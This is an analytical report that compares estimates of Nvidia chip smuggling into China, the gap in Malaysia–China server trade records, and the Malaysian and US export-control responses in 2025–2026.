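Epoch AI estimated total smuggling twice, once from evidence of chips being diverted from the lawful supply chain and once from evidence of chips being resold to buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly agree because they count the same chips at different stages.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of that computing power, so the estimate depends heavily on where those servers went.

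Epoch then discounts the allegations, because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, and between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall.

Finally, Epoch divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. Its median estimate is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). For this estimate, Epoch draws on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments.

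A simplified version of the calculation takes the midpoint for the two big cases and counts the others in full:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,000
- all other cases: 30,000
- total, after the discount for accuracy: 191,000 × 0.8 = 153,000
- total, including undetected smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's median for this side is 530,000. In the simplified version, lowering only the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the answer from 191,000 to 1.5 million, a range almost as wide as Epoch's full interval. The detection rate therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is a guess based on analogy with other crimes.

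The second estimate, based on resale, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then scales the result up because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a seller whom a journalist could find. Epoch's median estimate is that 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers.

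For example, 70 sellers with average sales of 2,000 chips would sell 140,000 a year, and dividing by 0.82 gives 171,000. The total would be 43,000 if the average were 500 chips and 427,000 if it were 5,000.

Epoch widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers for 2025 because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allows for bigger sellers between April and July, while the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

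Epoch ran both calculations as Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range and works out the total. The spread of totals shows how much the assumed ranges affect the result, but it doesn't test whether those ranges are right.

Epoch then averaged the simulated totals from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because indictments provide specific quantities.

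| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than either side's own interval, because averaging usually pairs a very low total on one side with a higher one on the other. The two sides share some evidence, so their errors may be related and some of this apparent gain in certainty may not be real. Five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch acknowledges that the chips in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. If the simulation had instead picked one side at random each time, the interval would have started between 180,000 and 230,000.

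Epoch estimates that the median of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total computing power. It also says that the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

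### Two earlier estimates

Epoch took much of its resale model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch gives their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000.

Grunewald and Fist took their number of sellers from a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 distributors, which they halved and doubled to get a range. Their own searches of three Chinese websites found a similar number of sellers. The searches also found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They assumed that each seller moved 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year, the same range Epoch used.

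Grunewald and Fist also modelled smuggling by cloud companies in South and South-East Asia that buy chips in bulk and divert at least 40% of them. They gave this only about a 20% chance of happening on a large scale in 2024, in addition to smuggling by smaller sellers. Investigators now suspect Megaspeed of something very similar. If more than one such company was active that year, the estimate of 140,000 chips could easily be too low.

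*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Epoch dates this estimate to April 2025. That is apparently a mistake, because the article discusses the Supermicro case, and the company's co-founder was arrested on 19 March 2026, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by the British think tank BISI.

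| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch | 103,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

All figures in the table are medians in H100-equivalents, and Epoch's annual medians don't add up exactly to its total. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 and counted every chip as an H100. Epoch counts the same chips as fewer H100-equivalents because Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were older A100s. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would fall to 415,000.

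The three estimates are similar partly because they share inputs. Epoch reused the CNAS assumptions about sellers, ChinaTalk reused the CNAS total, and both relied on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. If the Wall Street Journal had missed most of the sellers, all three estimates would probably be too low.

New cases have also repeatedly raised the estimates. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was eleven times that. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

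ChinaTalk counted China's chips from every source, including those rented abroad, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a separate check, the author's colleague Nick Corvino got almost the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI models need. But this check could easily miss a large error in the smuggling figure, because ChinaTalk's range for rented chips alone runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

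Epoch's April estimate appears to be the latest estimate of total smuggling across all routes. In its October 2026 database of AI chip imports, Epoch used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The April report implies a similar share, about 9%, since it equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. But the 10% includes lawful as well as smuggled chips, so the match doesn't confirm the smuggling estimate. Juniewicz also worked on both the report and the database.

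Agreement with Epoch's data on who owns AI chips would be even weaker evidence for the $3 billion figure because, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), those data have included Epoch's own smuggling estimate since 30 April.

### How much computing power could $3.15 billion buy?

To compare the Malaysian gap with these estimates, we divide it by a price per H100-equivalent. That price varies widely across the cases in Epoch's April report. Megaspeed's missing hardware works out at about $15,000 per H100-equivalent ($1.7 billion ÷ 111,000), while the H100s in the Singapore fraud case cost $25,000 each. The table applies these and other prices to the whole $3.15 billion.

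| Source of the price | Price per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in the gap | Share of the 660,000 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed hardware, about 80% B200s | $15,000 | 210,000 | 32% |
| Supermicro servers, about half B200s | $17,700 | 178,000 | 27% |
| Black-market sales in 2025, about 55% B200s | $22,700 | 139,000 | 21% |
| H100s in the Singapore case | $25,000 | 126,000 | 19% |
| Price implied by Grunewald and Fist | $30,000 | 105,000 | 16% |
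| A broker's purchase of 4,800 chips | $37,500 | 84,000 | 13% |
| Black-market H100s | $50,000 | 63,000 | 10% |

The $30,000 figure comes from a note on profits. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers who sold 100,000 chips at 1.3 times the normal price would make $900 million before expenses, which implies a normal price of $30,000 per chip.

The $3 billion gap is 32% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling at $15,000 per H100, and 19% at $25,000. Epoch's own conversion, about 150,000 H100s, gives 23%. The higher prices would apply if Chinese importers declared what the final buyers paid.

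The $3.15 billion gap would represent fewer chips but more computing power if the chips were newer than H100s. It would cover 126,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but only 93,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed's hardware cost. Those 93,000 chips would have the computing power of about 206,000 H100s. Even with a smuggler's mark-up, the B200s and other chips sold on the black market in 2025 cost less per H100-equivalent than H100s did at the manufacturer's price.

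The gap probably contained fewer B200s than Megaspeed's hardware did because, as ChinaTalk notes, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were not shipping until the very end of 2024, about nine months into the period. If half the value consisted of H100s at $25,000 and half of newer hardware at $15,000, the total would be:

63,000 + 105,000 = 168,000 H100-equivalents

That is 25% of the April median. The prices in the Chinese customs records are another reason to doubt that B200s filled the gap, since eight B200s at $34,000 each would cost $272,000, far above the recorded range.

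All these figures still treat the entire gap as smuggling.

### Why the totals can't be added together

The April estimate of 660,000 H100s is meant to cover all smuggling into China, detected or not, so it already includes whatever came through Malaysia. Adding the 150,000 H100s in the trade gap would count chips twice. The trade figure can still change how likely we think a higher or lower total is.

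Adding the gap to the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged cases could also count some chips twice. In one of those cases, which Grunewald and Fist describe based on reporting by The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later.

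Epoch counts this order as evidence of both diversion and resale, which is reasonable because it makes a separate estimate from each. If the servers left Malaysia after March 2024 and Chinese customs recorded them as Malaysian, the customs gap would include them too. In that case, adding the gap to the list would count the same 2,400 chips twice.

The larger cases may also overlap with the gap. Servers in the Singapore fraud case went to Malaysia, and so did much of Megaspeed's hardware. BISI says the alleged Supermicro scheme also used intermediaries in South-East Asia, "such as Malaysia". If every server in the gap belonged to a case already on Epoch's list, the combined total would still be 282,000. If none did, it would be between 408,000 (at a price of $25,000) and 492,000 (at $15,000). There is no good way to choose a figure between those extremes without serial numbers or shipment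 dates.

Epoch's April estimate relies on what prosecutors, journalists and sellers disclosed, so an exaggerated indictment would distort it. The gap in the customs data comes from routine declarations by importers and exporters, which a customs rule about country of origin would distort. Even if the two methods count some of the same chips, they are a better check on each other than the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates are, because neither error would affect both.

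### Does the gap point to a low or a high total?

The April estimate covers two full years, while Epoch's newsletter gives the gap for only the fifteen months from April 2024 through June 2025. A fairer comparison uses those fifteen months for both. In Epoch's model, about 82% of the 2024 smuggling, or about 131,000 H100-equivalents, happened after March. If half the 2025 smuggling happened by the end of June, that adds 240,000, for a total of about 370,000. The table scales the ends of Epoch's interval in the same way.

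| All smuggling through 2025 | Scaled to April 2024–June 2025 | Gap's share at $25,000 | Gap's share at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 163,000 | 77% | 129% |
| 660,000 (median) | 370,000 | 34% | 57% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 900,000 | 14% | 23% |

At the low end of Epoch's range for total smuggling into China, Malaysia would have to account for at least three-quarters of the total. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, its share would exceed 100%, which is impossible. Smugglers also used Vietnam, India and other routes, so the lowest totals look unlikely if the whole gap consists of smuggled chips.

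The Financial Times report of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips over about three months of 2025 supports the same conclusion. Without the black-market mark-up, those chips would have cost $170 million to $220 million a month. The Malaysian gap alone averages $210 million a month. If that gap consists of smuggled chips at the manufacturer's price, either nearly all the smuggling went through Malaysia or, as seems more likely, the newspaper found only part of it.

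None of this is evidence for the high end over the median. Malaysia could plausibly have handled half or a fifth of all smuggling, and its customs figures can't show how much went through other countries.

The gap could help with the detection rate, the biggest unknown in the April estimate. If the gap consisted entirely of smuggled chips, the share of it that known cases explain would show how much of the Malaysian smuggling investigators had found. But the answer depends almost completely on Megaspeed:

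- **Its missing chips all went to China.** Together with the Singapore cases, they would explain 66% of the gap. If investigators had detected the same share of smuggling everywhere, Epoch's 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 425,000.
- **None of them did.** The Singapore cases alone would explain 12% of the gap. The known cases would fall to 171,000, and the same calculation would give a total of about 1.4 million.

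Both versions are rough because they take the other allegations at face value, assume that all the servers in the Singapore cases reached China, and apply one country's detection rate to every route. Under either version, though, clearing Megaspeed would not necessarily lower the estimate of total smuggling. It would remove the largest Malaysian case, but if the gap still consisted of smuggled chips, investigators would have missed far more of them than they now think.

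In November, Free Malaysia Today carried reports of Blackwell chips at the Shanghai site tied to Megaspeed's founder. The reports make it somewhat more likely that some of the company's chips reached China. Epoch's range for Megaspeed doesn't reflect them because it dates from April. But they account for far fewer than 50,000 chips.

The customs figures cast doubt on the bottom of Epoch's range only to the extent that we already believe smuggling explains most of the gap. If smuggled chips made up only a third of the $3.15 billion and the rest was lawful trade, they would amount to 42,000 to 70,000 H100-equivalents. That is 26% to 43% of the low-end total for the same months, which is quite plausible for one major route.

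## Malaysia's permit rule, the narrowing of the gap and the American response

Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced AI chips on 14 July 2025, two weeks after the end of the fifteen-month period for which Epoch's newsletter reports a mirror gap. The gap seems to have narrowed at about that time. If the permit rule caused the narrowing, that would be good evidence that smuggling accounted for the gap. But US policy, Chinese policy and police pressure on suppliers also changed within a few months of each other.

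### What exporters have to do

The Malaysian government based the permit rule on an existing law, section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on the country's list of strategic items. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the clause lets the trade ministry control such goods if it is known or reasonably believed that they may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The announcement came a week after reports that Washington might restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

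The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires exporters to give the ministry a minimum of 30 days' notice when they know or reasonably suspect that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". This means work on weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people who do such work. The definition is an awkward basis for a rule about AI servers, because selling H100s to a Chinese internet company would not obviously qualify.

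In practice, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry asks for more. Under its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, exporters must email an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical thresholds or they cannot tell whether it does. The form covers the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, the intended use and the final destination. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. To get one, the exporter must supply a re-export licence from the country of origin, so a smuggler would have to obtain a US licence or lie to the ministry.

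The guideline's list of penalties still refers to the section 12 duty. An exporter who skipped the form might argue in court that nothing about the sale suggested weapons.

The thresholds depend mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

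1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The rule covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any computer or electronic assembly that contains one. It can also cover slower data-centre chips if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The scores below use Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Approximate score | Under the Malaysian rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Yes |
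| B200 | 36,000 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | No |

The H20 falls just outside the permit rule, which would cover it if it had a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 points per square millimetre. Its density is about 2.9. Malaysia adopted the thresholds the United States set in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. A Malaysian exporter could therefore send H20 servers to China under the normal export procedure. If lawful H20 servers accounted for the gap, the permit rule is unlikely to have closed it.

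The rule covers exports, transit and transshipment, including through free industrial and commercial zones. Trade statistics are narrower because they normally leave out goods in transit. The rule doesn't cover imports or stop a company from keeping servers in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese customers.

An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million (about $5 million), roughly the price of 25 H100 servers. Someone moving hundreds of servers at a time could treat such a fine as a business expense, so the prison sentence is probably the stronger deterrent.

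The ministry also lists warning signs for exporters to check, including large deals with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, and unusually large numbers of chips for a data centre with no clear purpose. The 2,400-chip order that Grunewald and Fist described, which involved a Malaysian shell company and rented data-centre space, would have matched several of these signs.

### Why the gap may have narrowed

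The evidence that the gap narrowed is indirect. If Epoch's totals for "2024–25" cover two full calendar years, China recorded almost no server imports from Malaysia after June 2025. At the earlier rate, imports in the second half of 2025 would have added $1.5 billion to the total.

The same reasoning applies to Malaysia's figure. At about $40 million a month, Malaysia would have recorded another $240 million of server exports to China in the second half of 2025. That would have raised the rounded total to at least $0.8 billion, but it stayed at $0.6 billion. On this reading, the trade nearly disappeared from both countries' records. Neither inference holds if "2024–25" was only a loose label for the period covered.

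Each possible cause would leave different traces.

| What changed | China's server imports from Malaysia | Malaysia's server exports to China | Where else it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling fell | Fall | Little change | Higher black-market prices in China |
| Smugglers moved to other countries | Fall | Little change | New gaps between China and those countries |
| Both sides began to call servers parts | Fall | Little change, or a fall | A jump in China's imports of computer parts from Malaysia |
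| Chinese importers began to name Taiwan as the origin | Fall | Little change | A wider gap between China and Taiwan |
| Malaysia began to record lawful sales to China properly | Little change | Rise | Lower Malaysian exports to Singapore or Hong Kong |
| Chinese buyers wanted fewer of these servers | Fall | Fall | A similar fall in imports from other countries |

Better recording of lawful sales is the easiest explanation to reject, because it would have raised Malaysia's figure towards China's without changing China's.

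Smuggling plausibly fell, but the permit was not necessarily the cause. Singapore police had raided several server buyers in February 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). If a few large buyers had supplied most of the smuggled servers, much of that supply could have ended before Malaysia introduced the permit.

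Monthly figures could help identify the cause of the fall. A fall that started in March or June would point to the police and suppliers rather than the ministry. Because of the 30-day notice period, an exporter who emailed the form on the first day could not have shipped until 13 August, so declared exports of the covered servers should also have stopped for about a month and then resumed.

Smugglers could instead have switched countries. The United States has since treated several of Malaysia's neighbours as risky, putting seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Those listings are little evidence of what smugglers did in mid-2025. A switch could be tested by checking whether China's gaps with Thailand, Indonesia or Vietnam opened as its gap with Malaysia closed.

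The permit rule gave Malaysian exporters a reason to describe servers as something else, and smugglers did so in both of the 2026 airport seizures. But false descriptions would narrow the gap only if the Chinese importer used the same ones. If only the exporter lies, the gap widens, because Malaysia's recorded server exports fall and China's recorded server imports don't. The importer could repeat the false description by copying the exporter's invoice, and the trade data would then show a surge in computer parts.

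Lower demand is the only cause in the table that would clearly reduce both countries' figures, and the history of the H20 provides a candidate. The United States blocked the chip in April 2025, and when it relented in July, Chinese authorities restricted imports. Trade in H20 servers through Malaysia would have dried up that spring and not recovered. Demand for banned chips shows no such drop, since the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of them entering China between April and July. The disappearance of openly declared trade therefore slightly favours the view that H20s made up a good part of the Malaysian total. (The permit could have discouraged some lawful exporters too, but H20 sellers didn't need one.)

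Beijing changed its policy again in July 2026 and let AI companies buy the H200. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. Lawful H200s may have reduced demand for smuggled ones in late 2026, but they came a year too late to explain a narrowing of the gap in summer 2025.

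### What the 2026 figures add

The most detailed customs figures for 2026 come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that the servers China records importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan records exporting to China. They attribute the gap to China's country-of-origin rule, which counts a Taiwanese server as an import from Taiwan even if it arrives through Malaysia.

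The comparison with Taiwan is one of the checks that could separate smuggling from record-keeping. Large-scale diversion of Taiwanese servers would produce the observed result, but lawful trade can produce it too. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Licensed H200s also add to the gap if China counts them as Taiwanese. US policy requires a US laboratory to test them before they go to China, so Taiwan would record an export to the United States while China would record an import from Taiwan.

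Their stronger evidence is price. Servers linked to Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each after a steep rise in 2026, and the 30 servers that customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in October averaged about $400,000. These are almost certainly AI servers. The price is far above the $80,000 to $150,000 that Epoch found for China's earlier imports from Malaysia, and much too high for a server with eight H20s. But if the average includes deliveries to Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, it doesn't show how many machines went on to China.

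Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. That is $1 billion a month over eleven months, nearly five times the average monthly gap for Malaysia in Epoch's period. The comparison is loose because their figure covers more than Malaysia. They believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, which would make Malaysia a secondary route. They also go too far in calling the public trade data "infallible".

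These figures make it unlikely that smuggling into China as a whole stopped after Malaysia introduced its permit, but they don't show whether it continued through Malaysia. Smugglers may have moved to Indonesia, or kept using Malaysia while importers named Taiwan as the origin.

The Taiwanese figures support the general claim of large-scale smuggling but make the Malaysian gap a less reliable measure of it. If Chinese customs applies the origin rule as strictly as Nanos and colleagues describe, the gap Juniewicz measured should not have included Taiwanese servers diverted through Malaysia.

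Monthly data on Chinese imports by both country of origin and country of consignment would resolve much of this uncertainty, because they would show which servers were made in Taiwan and last sold from Malaysia. Officials could also compare each month's Chinese imports with the Malaysian ministry's assessment forms, which have listed the declared end user and destination of each shipment since July 2025.

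### Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reports. Three days later his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether that was lawful.

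The same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, responded to the suggestion that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. "There has not been any indication of that," he said. He added that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request and that Malaysia would cooperate. Since the ministry had only just said it was checking, he was probably describing what officials had heard so far. He also spoke before Gigabyte traced a server from Malaysia to Shanghai.

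Chips re-exported before 14 July 2025 needed no special Malaysian permit, so the ministry could find that Speedmatrix had sent thousands of them to China and still conclude that it broke no Malaysian permit rule. A finding that all re-exports were "in accordance with the law" would therefore not rule out smuggling in the American sense.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a finding of large-scale diversion. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, lost RM5.5 billion, about an eighth of its market value, in under a week.

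Singapore's authorities complained on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in their investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Singapore does not enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police had to look for offences under Singaporean law, such as lying to a supplier. Evidence about where the servers went could have helped them show that a buyer had lied.

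The US Departments of Commerce and Justice instead emphasised the joint inspection of June 2025 as an example of officials from the two countries working together. Both accounts could be accurate, since US agents can visit a company with local police without handing over their files. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that the two governments discussed the case in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking. By 24 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was describing active cooperation on enforcing chip controls, according to the Straits Times journalist Wong (2026) in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

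### What the new US rule does

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Two of its parts are relevant to Malaysia, and one of them is about smuggling.

One part deals with rented computing. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

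Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the same score that Malaysia uses for single chips. That equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

These chips would fit in 95 eight-chip servers. They would draw roughly one megawatt, excluding cooling, while Malaysia's data centres have 1,400 megawatts of capacity. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings. Operators already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

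The other part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The agency's reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so one Malaysian company may need US permission to sell its servers to another.

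In 2024 and 2025 most Malaysian buyers could receive H100s without a US licence, which gave smugglers a loophole. The licence requirement for these five countries closes it, because American officials can now examine the buyer before the servers leave.

A licence requirement won't stop every false buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork, which could also deceive a licensing officer. The exemption for US companies is another weakness, because the two people charged in the El Monte case allegedly shipped chips to China from a company in California.

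By contrast, the rules on rented computing would not have affected Epoch's gap, because rented servers don't cross the Chinese border. They could increase smuggling, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent B200s in Malaysia has more reason to pay a smuggler for them. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, so more used servers may soon be available in the region.

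In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule entirely as a measure against remote access. (An executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US regulations.) Neither the release nor the joint statement on Megaspeed mentions Epoch or customs data.

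US work on remote access also began before Juniewicz published the Malaysian figures in September. In August, US officials were already studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that industry might see a draft of the controls as soon as September.

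The origin of the licence for the five countries is harder to trace. WireScreen says it followed "reports tying Chinese imports of restricted chips to companies operating in Malaysia and Singapore", but does not name the reports. Epoch's analysis concerned countries rather than companies, so WireScreen's account is not evidence that the analysis influenced the rule.

More restrictions may follow. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and the agency has threatened import restrictions and further licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Two bills, RASA and MATCH, were still pending in Congress on 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues. RASA, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export-control law to remote use of controlled technology, while MATCH mainly concerns chipmaking equipment.

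Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. If the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records shrinks further in 2027, the reason could be a shortage of new servers in Malaysia, whether or not smuggling caused the original gap.
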